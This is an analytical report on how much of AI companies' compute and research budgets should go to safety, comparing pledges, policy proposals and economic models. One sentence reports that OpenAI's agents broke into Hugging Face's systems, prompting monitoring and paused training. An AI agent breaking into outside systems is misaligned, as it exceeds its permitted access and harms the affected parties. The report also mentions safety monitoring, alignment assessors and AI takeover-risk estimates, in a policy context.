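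The right label for a project also depends on the purpose of the count. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose rules for limiting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than let a company disguise capabilities work as something else, so a count under such rules would leave doubtful projects out of the safety total. A company describing its own safety efforts has an incentive to include them, so the two counts could produce very different safety shares from the same records.

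Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses little compute as negligible. This suits their purpose, because such work uses almost none of the resource they want to limit. It would be a mistake when measuring safety's share, because some of the most useful safety research may need a few good researchers but little compute.

Better records would help with some of this. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job its chips run, including the hours used and details such as the type of work. The company would then sort the jobs into capabilities and other work, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen warn that a company determined to cheat could defeat a basic version, but they think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

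An error of that size would be acceptable for measuring the change that Dean and Larsen illustrate, in which capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute, but it would be too large for measuring safety's share. If the 6 percent refers to all of a company's compute, the possible error is bigger than Anthropic's entire safety share, which is about 4 percent on that basis.

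Outside checks are beginning, but they don't yet cover the share given to safety. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor key measurements, including those it published in September. Six AI and chip companies also agreed in a White House accord that month to have independent auditors assess their safety controls. Gan notes that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. An auditor could therefore approve a company's controls without asking how much it spends on safety.

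## What safety shares have been proposed for AI?

Proposed safety shares for AI range from 5 percent of a research budget to 25 percent of all the compute a company uses. The two best-known figures date from 2023, when a group of prominent scientists asked for at least one third of AI research budgets and OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had at the time. No developer or public program with a measurable share has reached one third, and people familiar with OpenAI's work say the team it set up never received close to 20 percent of the compute. None of the proposals includes an estimate of how much safety research AI needs.

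### One third of research budgets

In October 2023, a week before governments met for an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other academics and experts asked for at least one third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton helped develop the methods behind modern AI. The final version of their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, was published in *Science* in May 2024 and asks "major tech companies and public funders" for the same share.

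The numerator covers a broad range of work, including research on supervising AI systems that produce convincing but false answers, on how systems behave in unfamiliar situations, and on tests for dangerous abilities. It also includes work on bias, which is closer to ELSI research, and on defending society against AI-enabled attacks, which Delaney and Guest left out of their count of safety papers. The phrase "ethical use" could also cover compliance spending.

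Bengio and colleagues argue for spending much more on safety because the risks are very large, being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early, and bigger training runs alone won't solve the safety problems. They also cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. These are good reasons for a separate safety budget, but they don't explain why the share should be a third rather than a quarter or a half. Bengio and colleagues also admit that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time, so they could hardly have calculated what a solution would cost.

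They describe a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but if a company divides its research budget between safety and capabilities, giving a third to safety leaves twice as much for capabilities. The two amounts would be equal only if another third went to something else, such as product engineering. Bengio and Hinton had reportedly argued earlier for a one-to-one ratio, which would give safety half of a budget split only between the two.

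Gillian Hadfield, a co-author, said that a third "should be the minimum". The University of Oxford announcement that quotes her, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, compares the US AI Safety Institute's budget of $10 million with the FDA's $6.7 billion. But the FDA spends much of its money reviewing products and inspecting factories, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much research AI safety requires.

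VentureBeat reported that Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, objected to the proposal at once because he thought the risks did not call for such urgent measures. In the same week as the proposal, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a fund for independent safety research, described in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The companies and philanthropists together committed a little over $10 million. That would be about a third of a $30 million research budget, but each company was spending far more than $30 million on AI.

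If Anthropic had devoted a third of its compute for training, research and internal work to safety in the first half of 2026, that third would have cost nearly $2 billion, about five and a half times what its 6 percent safety share implies.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

Three months before the scientists' call, OpenAI had made a more specific promise. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years to superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI created a Superalignment team and gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. It did not explain why the work would need 20 percent of its compute.

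OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the amount promised would not grow when the company bought more chips. OpenAI never told the team how to spread the 20 percent over four years, according to a source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth.

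The difference is large. Suppose the compute secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and OpenAI's total compute then doubled every year. Over the four years, the company would do 1,500 units of work.

| Interpretation | Safety work over four years | Share of all work | Share in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 80 units | 5.3 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 5 units every year | 20 units | 1.3 percent | 0.6 percent |
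| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 20 units | 1.3 percent | 2.1 percent |

Even under the most generous interpretation, OpenAI could keep its promise in full and still give safety only about 5 percent of its compute.

According to Kahn's six sources, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total compute never came close to 20 percent of what the company had in July 2023. The team published an experiment in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage of chips prevented more ambitious work. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people, less than a year after announcing it.

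The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. But Leike's public complaint supports the sources' account, as do the details they gave about how the company allocated chips.

That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI in a letter whether it would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage it was actually giving to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise of 20 percent over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company" (Engadget, *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, 2024).

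Altman presented this as the same commitment, and the original announcement partly supports him. OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute, so the Superalignment team's small allocation doesn't by itself prove that the company broke its commitment. But the 20 percent was for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described work on the safety of current products as additional. Counting all safety work makes the target much easier to meet.

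The four years end in July 2027. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any measurement of how much of the 20 percent it has delivered.

Another 20 percent figure appeared in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training and put the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20 percent. If that means 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of other work, monitoring takes up a sixth of the total. The monitoring uses a substantial amount of compute, but like Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, it is closer to compliance spending than to research.

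### A minimum set by government

The same summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to slow down automated AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals. One would require frontier developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for "transparent" safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies could meet the safety minimum partly by donating compute to nonprofit safety groups.

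The proposal's percentages are shares of all of a company's compute, which makes it much more demanding than it looks. Serving paying customers and free users took about a third of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, so the company would have to double that share. Research would get the remaining 30 percent of compute, and safety would take 25 percentage points of that, or 83 percent of research compute.

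Reserving most compute for customers slows capabilities research while letting companies keep earning money, and the safety minimum directs much of the remaining compute to safety research. The AI Futures Project says that the customer minimum alone would slow development enough, and that it combined the two to balance safety with feasibility. It offers 70 and 25 percent as examples and doesn't derive them from an estimate of risk.

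It did model how the minimums would affect the speed of progress. The model assumes that safety research would also advance capabilities, as much as spending an extra 5 percent of compute directly on capabilities would. In effect, a fifth of the safety compute would go toward the capabilities progress that the policy is meant to slow down.

The AI Futures Project recommends starting with a low safety minimum, such as 5 percent rather than 25, so that nobody would have to worry "even if all of it were effectively spent on capabilities". Regulators would adjust the rules until companies were producing useful safety research, then raise the minimum. The group wants pilot programs of 5 to 20 percent now and much stricter limits once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030.

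The group's preferred long-term policy would set a limit on risk instead of a fixed safety share. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep that chance below the limit. As an example, the group suggests an average of about 1 percent a month for each of three companies. At that rate, their combined risk would reach 40 percent in about 17 months, the level the group thinks the United States could achieve by itself while staying ahead of China. Each company would spend whatever it took to stay under the limit, much as drug companies pay for the trials that regulators require.

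This approach ties spending to danger more directly than a percentage does, but it requires assessors to tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent risk. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would press assessors for low estimates, and that a government could abuse these subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. A compute minimum is cruder but harder to manipulate in that way. The US government has not adopted any of these minimums.

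### Proposals based on the Human Genome Project

Lilian Coral, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, wants Congress to fund a public AI program modeled on the Human Genome Project. Universities, national laboratories and companies in several countries would build an open language model and invest in ethical, legal and social safeguards. She cites the genome project's 5 percent for ELSI research as part of the model to follow, but doesn't specify a percentage for AI.

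Coral's main concern is that governments focus too much on the dangers of AI and too little on developing it for public benefit. Her share would therefore cover mostly ethics and social research, and it would be a percentage of a public program's budget, not of frontier developers' own spending. Allen and Real World Data Science, who also recommend the genome project as a precedent, focus mainly on public research too.

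A 5 percent rule would matter more to governments than to Anthropic. Five percent of the roughly $3 billion that US civilian agencies were spending on AI research each year would be $150 million, compared with the $21 million that agencies had explicitly labelled for AI safety. In Canada, the rule would have raised funding for the AI Safety Institute from C$50 million to C$120 million. Anthropic already reports 6 percent of its research compute as safety work, so it could meet the rule without changing anything if technical research were accepted in place of ethics and social studies.

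The precedent is also little help in choosing a percentage. Coral describes the set-aside as a required 5 percent in one passage and "up to 5 percent" in another, and the figure doesn't appear to be based on an estimate of what the research would cost.

### Pledges in the 2026 debate

Some prominent commitments during the 2026 debate about slowing AI development were percentages of something other than research. In October, Anthropic promised 5 percent of its stock to a fund for public benefit, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The board could add another 2 percent each time the company's value rose by half above a baseline it had not yet disclosed. The fund could donate to nonprofits, pay groups of people directly, or help with AI's effects on jobs. Some of the money might reach safety researchers, but Anthropic didn't reserve any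 for them, so the 5 percent isn't a safety share.

Altman supported slower development in September, as reported in Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. He said that safety evaluations and monitoring are expensive but would be worth the cost. OpenAI now writes a safety case before some training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. If it delays a run until the safety case is convincing, its safety spending will depend on how hard each model is to make safe, and the share could be higher or lower than 20 percent.

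### Comparing the numbers

The table converts the proposals to the same two denominators, using Anthropic's division of compute in the first half of 2026, when about 66 percent went to training, research and internal use. It treats shares of budgets as if they were shares of compute. The 25 percent row also assumes the 70 percent minimum for customers, which would shrink research to 30 percent of compute. OpenAI's promise can't be converted because it was a share of the compute the company had in 2023.

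| Proposal | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Genome-style set-aside of 5 percent | 5 percent | 3 percent |
| Anthropic's reported share, for comparison | 6 percent | 4 percent |
| AI Futures Project, starting minimum | 8 percent | 5 percent |
| Bengio and colleagues | 33 percent | 22 percent |
| AI Futures Project, later minimum | 83 percent | 25 percent |

The last two rows are close as shares of all compute, but the one-third proposal would still let Anthropic spend 44 percent of its compute on other research, compared with 5 percent under the AI Futures minimums.

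Only the proposals modeled on the genome project are based on a precedent. Bengio and colleagues and the AI Futures Project judge that AI could cause a catastrophe, then choose round numbers that would change companies' priorities. OpenAI started from a deadline for solving a technical problem and did not explain how it arrived at its share. Gan has since used an economic model to examine whether extra safety compute should come from compute that serves customers or from capabilities research.

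### How a company could relabel its work

Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in the share-offering documents quoted by Gan. The same chips can serve customers, train a new model or run a safety experiment, so a company can raise its reported safety share by relabeling a job.

For example, a company might train one model to find mistakes in another model's code. This is safety research, because people will need help checking work they can't fully understand. But the company can also use the checker to reward the other model for writing correct code, which improves that model's programming ability. If the company labels the whole project as safety, its safety share rises while its capabilities research continues as before.

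A company could also count operational work such as monitoring toward a 20 percent requirement. If monitoring took up a sixth of its compute, the company would need only another 3 percent or so. It could also give safety researchers its oldest chips and report the share in hours of chip use rather than in calculations performed, or repeat routine tests to use up the required amount. A rule that didn't define safety research and how to measure compute might not prohibit any of these practices.

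The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish what they do with their safety compute, because auditors can check how much compute a job used more easily than what it was for. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would pay for all of that research but share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the results and code, which is easier than judging the research's purpose.

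However, a company may keep its best systems out of the program if it has to publish the code, and researchers learn most about the safety of an advanced model by working with that model. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions for details such as a model's design and let researchers ask auditors for more exceptions. Findings that could help people get around safeguards might also need an exception. Each exception gives the company another way to hide capabilities work.

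The customer minimum needs similar protection, because a company could sell compute to an outside firm, have the firm use it to generate training data, and buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban frontier developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the minimum if penalties were severe, but would prefer auditors with the same access as employees.

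OpenAI has begun to give outsiders more access of this kind. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Their job is to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. They get a secure place to work on site and discussions with employees, both of which would also help an assessor check how the company uses its compute.

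Even good auditing would verify a large safety share more reliably than a small one. If the 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen consider achievable applies to all compute, a company that reported using 25 percent for safety would be using at least 19 percent, while one that reported 5 percent might be using none.

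## Can a past program's share show what AI's should be?

A past program's share can't show what AI's should be. Nobody seems to have set the best-known shares by estimating a danger, so applying one to AI means copying an arbitrary number. Two economists have started from the danger instead. Charles Jones of Stanford concludes that the United States could justify spending at least 1 percent of its national output on reducing AI risk, though his equations appear to leave out most of the cost. Gan models how a developer should divide its compute, but assumes the probability of catastrophe rather than estimating it.

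### The argument from precedent

People who cite the genome program rarely give the whole argument. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Responsible technology programs gave a certain share of their money, such as 5 percent, to research on safety or ethics.
2. AI is at least as dangerous as the technologies those programs developed.
3. A more dangerous technology should give at least as large a share to such research.
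4. Therefore, AI should give at least that share.

Some advocates of the precedent don't argue from danger. In a Stanford Social Innovation Review article, Lilian Coral objects to comparing AI with nuclear weapons and argues instead from the genome project's success. She credits its $3.8 billion in public funding with $796 billion in economic impact. That return may be a good reason to fund a public AI project, but it came from sequencing the genome, so it doesn't show whether 5 percent was the right share to spend on ethics.

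In Allen's article, Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School calls the genome set-aside "a symbol" that NIH thought ethics important enough to spend a lot of money on. A share can be such a symbol even if its size is arbitrary, but then almost any visible percentage would work.

### Which programs become precedents

An advocate can find a precedent for almost any share. The genome institute gives 5 percent of its extramural budget to ethics research. The agriculture department must give at least 2 percent of its biotechnology research money to risk research, while the share in synthetic biology was about 0.2 percent. The US nuclear regulator once spent nearly half its budget on research.

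Calling the genome project "responsible" does little to help choose which program to compare with AI, since people call it that largely because it set aside money for ethics research. People also remember the programs that announced a percentage. The internet is another common comparison for AI, but it gets left out of this argument because it had no famous set-aside.

A past share could still be a useful guide if the people who chose it had matched it to the danger. *Self-Critical Federal Science?* reports that when James Watson announced his share, he wanted to devote "real money" to problems that were "with us now, independent of the genome program". That reasoning supports spending a substantial sum, but it supports 2 or 10 percent as well as 5. Andrew Maynard came closer to matching money to danger when he requested $50 million a year for nanotechnology, but he based that figure on research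 needs and did not set it as a share.

Unless a past program's share was tied to the danger, nobody can tell whether that share is too high or too low for AI. The precedent from genetics is 5 percent. Suppose AI needs three times the share that genetics needed. If genetics needed 1 percent, AI needs 3 percent and the precedent is too high. If genetics needed 10 percent, AI needs 30 percent and the precedent is far too low.

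### Whether more danger means a larger share

The evidence that AI is at least as dangerous is largely expert opinion. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari warns that framing and overconfidence can bias such answers. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, who thought many of the questions took an "existential-risk perspective".

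Even if the researchers overestimated the risk from AI tenfold, it would still be far worse than the problems the genome project's ethics money addressed, such as insurers misusing test results. So AI is probably at least as dangerous as genetic testing. How AI compares with nuclear power or research on dangerous viruses is less certain, because both have already caused fatal accidents.

The premise that more danger calls for a larger share is the weakest, because the right share also depends on how much the technology costs to develop and how much research can reduce the danger. Suppose two technologies are equally dangerous, and $50 million of research would remove most of the risk from either. If one costs $1 billion to develop and the other $100 billion, their safety shares should be 5 percent and 0.05 percent. If no research could reduce a danger, a larger research budget would not help,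 though it might be right to slow the technology down or stop it.

### Objections to a fixed share

Even a well-chosen percentage would be hard to apply to AI, because most AI money is private. No public official manages Anthropic's budget the way Watson managed the one he took his share from. As *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* pointed out in 2016, private money for AI mostly comes in a commercial setting, so research on how commercial AI affects society may need more neutral funding that is accountable to voters.

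Governments can still use laws to influence private spending. They could require a minimum share for safety research, as the AI Futures Project proposes, or tax AI chips to pay for it, an idea Jones raises. A tax could fund researchers with no stake in a company's products, though those researchers might not get access to the company's newest models.

Another objection is that safety work overlaps with capabilities work. Lashkari observes that most of the safety measures Bengio and colleagues propose would also affect AI development. Defenders of a fixed share can reply that other industries face the same problem, since drug trials test safety and performance together. But the overlap does more harm in AI, because safety research that also improves capabilities can bring dangerous systems sooner, while counting a drug trial as safety spending doesn't make the drug more dangerous.

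*Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* recommends building safety research into technical projects. This might make the research more useful, but it would also make the safety share harder to measure.

The money a fixed share provides may also grow faster than researchers can use it well. Five percent of Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use would have risen from about $60 million in the first half of 2025 to $297 million a year later. The genome institute's ethics budget took 33 years to grow fifteenfold, which gave universities time to train people.

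However, a fast-growing budget is easier to spend on compute than on salaries, and AI systems can now do some of the research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Anthropic on an unsolved safety problem. Its models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in a similar amount of time. This was one company's test on one problem, so it's weak evidence that AI systems could make good use of a budget that grows fivefold in a year. A law could reduce waste by letting companies carry unspent money forward.

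Drug companies' spending on required trials suggests that regulation might make a set-aside unnecessary. A funder can also impose conditions. *ESR* (2021) describes a university where researchers can't receive grants from a major AI program until they complete an ethics and society review. In surveys and interviews, 58 percent of participating researchers felt that the review had influenced their project's design. The genome program, by contrast, paid for research but gained no power over anyone who ignored the results. In *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress*, Benowitz reported that Paul Billings of Stanford complained that the program had fallen short in creating a "regulatory arena".

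Fist and colleagues propose a rule based on risk thresholds. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move resources from that work to safety research or to wider use of existing AI, so its safety share would depend on how dangerous its research was.

But someone has to work out where the thresholds belong and how to tell when a company has crossed one. Fist and colleagues want the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write the guidelines for managing these risks, and they also ask Congress to give it at least $84 million a year. So even a plan based on regulation needs a budget for technical expertise.

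### What 5 percent would buy

A percentage also doesn't show the amount of money. The table applies 5 percent to Anthropic's compute and to two genome budgets. The $3.8 billion figure comes from Coral's article. ELSIhub gives the set-aside for 2023, which implies the budget listed beside it.

| Budget | Amount | 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use, first half of 2026 | $5.93 billion | $297 million |
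| Human Genome Project, 1988–2003 | $3.8 billion | $190 million |
| Genome institute's extramural budget, fiscal 2023 | about $470 million | $23.5 million |

At that rate, Anthropic would take less than four months to spend the equivalent of 5 percent of the genome project's total cost. Prices have roughly doubled since the project, so matching the buying power of that 5 percent would take about eight months. Anthropic would spend around 25 times as much per year as the genome institute spent on ethics research in 2023.

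The two kinds of research have different costs, so the larger sum isn't necessarily generous. An ethicist studying genetic discrimination needs a salary and perhaps some travel money, while a researcher testing a way to control an advanced AI model may need thousands of expensive chips. Anthropic's 5 percent would also cover only compute, not researchers' pay.

### Jones's model

Jones begins with the example of a 1 percent risk of death. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each person. If the danger is 20 years away, people could spread the payment over that time at $5,000 a year each. That is about 6 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of what a country produces) per person, which is about $85,000.

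Jones uses Covid to argue that such amounts are plausible, noting that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He concedes there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, but spending may remove only part of it. In the model, a typical person therefore divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. Humanity either goes extinct or survives at the end of a period of about ten years. The person should keep spending on safety until another dollar spent that way is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. At that point:

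**safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, so $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000 gives about 180. Jones first tries cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1 percent for the risk. Effectiveness times risk times the value of life is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so safety spending should be about 1.8 percent as large as consumption.

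His main results rest on more detailed assumptions:

- Without any safety spending, the risk of extinction is 1 percent.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. A second year's GDP would remove half of what was left, and so on.
- The lives of future generations have no value in the calculation.

With these assumptions, the model's best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The risk falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

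| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 percent |
| Risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Risk is 2 percent | 23.2 percent |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 percent |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 percent |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5 percent |
| A future generation counts as much as people alive today | 29.5 percent |

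Another reason danger alone can't determine a share is that spending also depends on how effective safety work is. Spending is lower than in the main case if the work is less effective, because much of the money would be wasted, and also if it is more effective, because a smaller amount removes most of the risk.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including a risk from 0 to 2 percent. The justified spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of the simulations. In 33 percent, no spending was justified because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

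In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His own simulations don't support that much confidence, since the right number is zero in a third of them.

The main result is also hard to reconcile with the $100,000 example. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The equations appear to include ten years of risk reduction but only one year of cost. Including all ten years of cost would reduce the 1.8 percent to about 0.2 percent and the best amount in the main case to zero. The simulations use the same equations, so their 8.1 percent average is probably also too high.

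The basic reasoning still works if safety spending is effective enough. Spending 1 percent of GDP on safety for one year costs about $850 a person. At $10 million a life, that would be worth the money if it reduced the risk of extinction by at least 0.0085 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.9915 percent. Jones's main case assumes a reduction of only about 0.0035 points for that money. Either figure could be right, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces this risk.

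### What Jones's critics dispute

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest much more, but doubts that people value preventing extinction as the sum of individual lives. She tests this with US spending on asteroid risk. By her rough estimate, the country spent about $3 billion for a 12-in-a-million reduction, over ten years, in the chance of an asteroid killing its population. With 340 million people, that would save an expected 4,000 or so lives, at roughly $0.75 million each. Under Jones's method, each life would be worth $7.5 million.

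At $0.75 million a life, a year of spending at 1 percent of GDP would have to reduce the AI risk by about 0.11 percentage points to be worthwhile. But what governments spend is weak evidence of what they should spend. Chevalier herself suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small probabilities. She also points out that countries can benefit from one another's spending without paying, which gives each a reason to spend too little.

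Lashkari questions the comparison with Covid because AI risk is more speculative and it's less clear what the money would buy. He also notes that the model includes only one spending decision, at the start, whereas people would learn about the danger as AI developed and could change their spending.

The economist Joshua Gans raises a more basic objection in *I think we will be ok*. He argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, research money would achieve little. But he probably overstates the case, because in Jones's framework even a very small reduction in risk could justify a large budget.

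Another objection is that the money might save more lives elsewhere. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* notes that some global health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life that Jones uses. This objection is serious for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible, but it matters less to a government deciding how much its own citizens would pay for their safety.

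Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and considers only how much to spend on making it safer. *The Economics of p(doom)* also finds that small risks of extinction justify very large spending, but it includes the option of not developing AI. In some cases, people in its model would prefer not to have AI at all.

Even if Jones's numbers were right, a developer couldn't use them to set a safety share. They cover spending on any way of reducing the risk, and they are shares of national output rather than of a research budget. His minimum, 1 percent of US GDP, is more than $310 billion, about nine times Anthropic's yearly operating costs at its 2026 rate. Lashkari estimated that AI investment was also about 1 percent of US GDP. A 5 percent safety share of that investment would be 0.05 percent of GDP, a twentieth of Jones's minimum.

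Current spending looks tiny beside these amounts. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. The estimate comes from grant databases, so it probably misses much of what companies spend on their own research.

### Gan's model

Gan asks the narrower question of whether a developer that must do more safety research should take the extra compute from its customers or from its capability research. The model begins when AI can automate coding and ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top human experts. Gan assumes that capability research gets 50 percent of compute at the start, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent.

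The probabilities of catastrophe are also assumptions. Gan takes a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI from an example by the AI Futures Project, then tries 25 percent. He calls the results a "conditional scenario" based on judgments about risk. The results show how changes in spending would affect the danger if those judgments were right.

In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later stage less dangerous. Half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, for example when a company studies models it already has in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute, so quadrupling that compute doubles it. Doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent therefore increases total learning by only about a fifth.

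A regulator also limits how much service customers can lose. In the main case, the limit is 11.5 percent of the service they would otherwise receive over the 18 months. The table shows the effect of several ways of dividing compute within that limit:

| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 50 percent | 5 percent | 45 percent | 75 percent |
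| Customers give up compute at a constant rate | 50 percent | 14.8 percent | 35.2 percent | 57.7 percent |
| Customers give up compute early, then get it back | 50 percent | 25.8, then 5 percent | 24.2, then 45 percent | 52.1 percent |
| Capability research gives up compute at a constant rate | 40.7 percent | 14.3 percent | 45 percent | 54.8 percent |

Early safety research does more good because its results protect people for longer. It also takes less away from customers, since the developer has fewer chips and weaker models at the start. A more finely adjusted schedule gives safety research more than a third of compute at first and returns it to 5 percent halfway through the advance in capabilities. This cuts the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the lower-risk case. A fixed share, whether 5 or 20 percent, would miss much of this benefit.

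The 14.8 percent follows from the limit on lost service, so it is not an estimate of how much safety research AI needs. If the regulator let customers lose 34.5 percent of their service instead, safety's constant share could rise to about 31 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 41 percent. The benefits of safety research are also partly assumed. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the danger from 75 to 40 percent, another judgment based on the AI Futures Project's example.

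Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately but doesn't delay new models. If the compute comes from capability research instead, customers keep their current service and safety researchers get more time, but better models arrive later. Halving capability research, for instance, would delay the end of the 18-month period by about four months.

Whether customers alone should give up compute, or capability research should too, depends largely on what happens to the chips used for capability research after that research ends. If customers can use them all, they lose a lot from a delay, so they're better off giving up some compute at the start. If customers can't use them, a delay does little harm, and capability research should give up compute too. In the main case, the dividing line is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the research ends. That line is the same whether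 the assumed chance of catastrophe is 75 or 25 percent, so this result depends less on guesses about the danger.

The answer also depends on how the developer already splits its compute. If capability research takes more than about 64 percent, cutting it should be worthwhile even if customers could use every chip freed. If all compute that doesn't serve paying customers counts as research, Anthropic's research share rose from at least 62 percent in 2025 to at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026, which would put it above that threshold. But that count includes free users and internal work, and without them the share could still be below 64 percent.

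Gan also tests what happens when safety research speeds up capabilities. In one main case, a regulator who had to choose a fixed split in advance without knowing whether this would happen could face a chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than a regulator who knew. Learning only whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce that difference.
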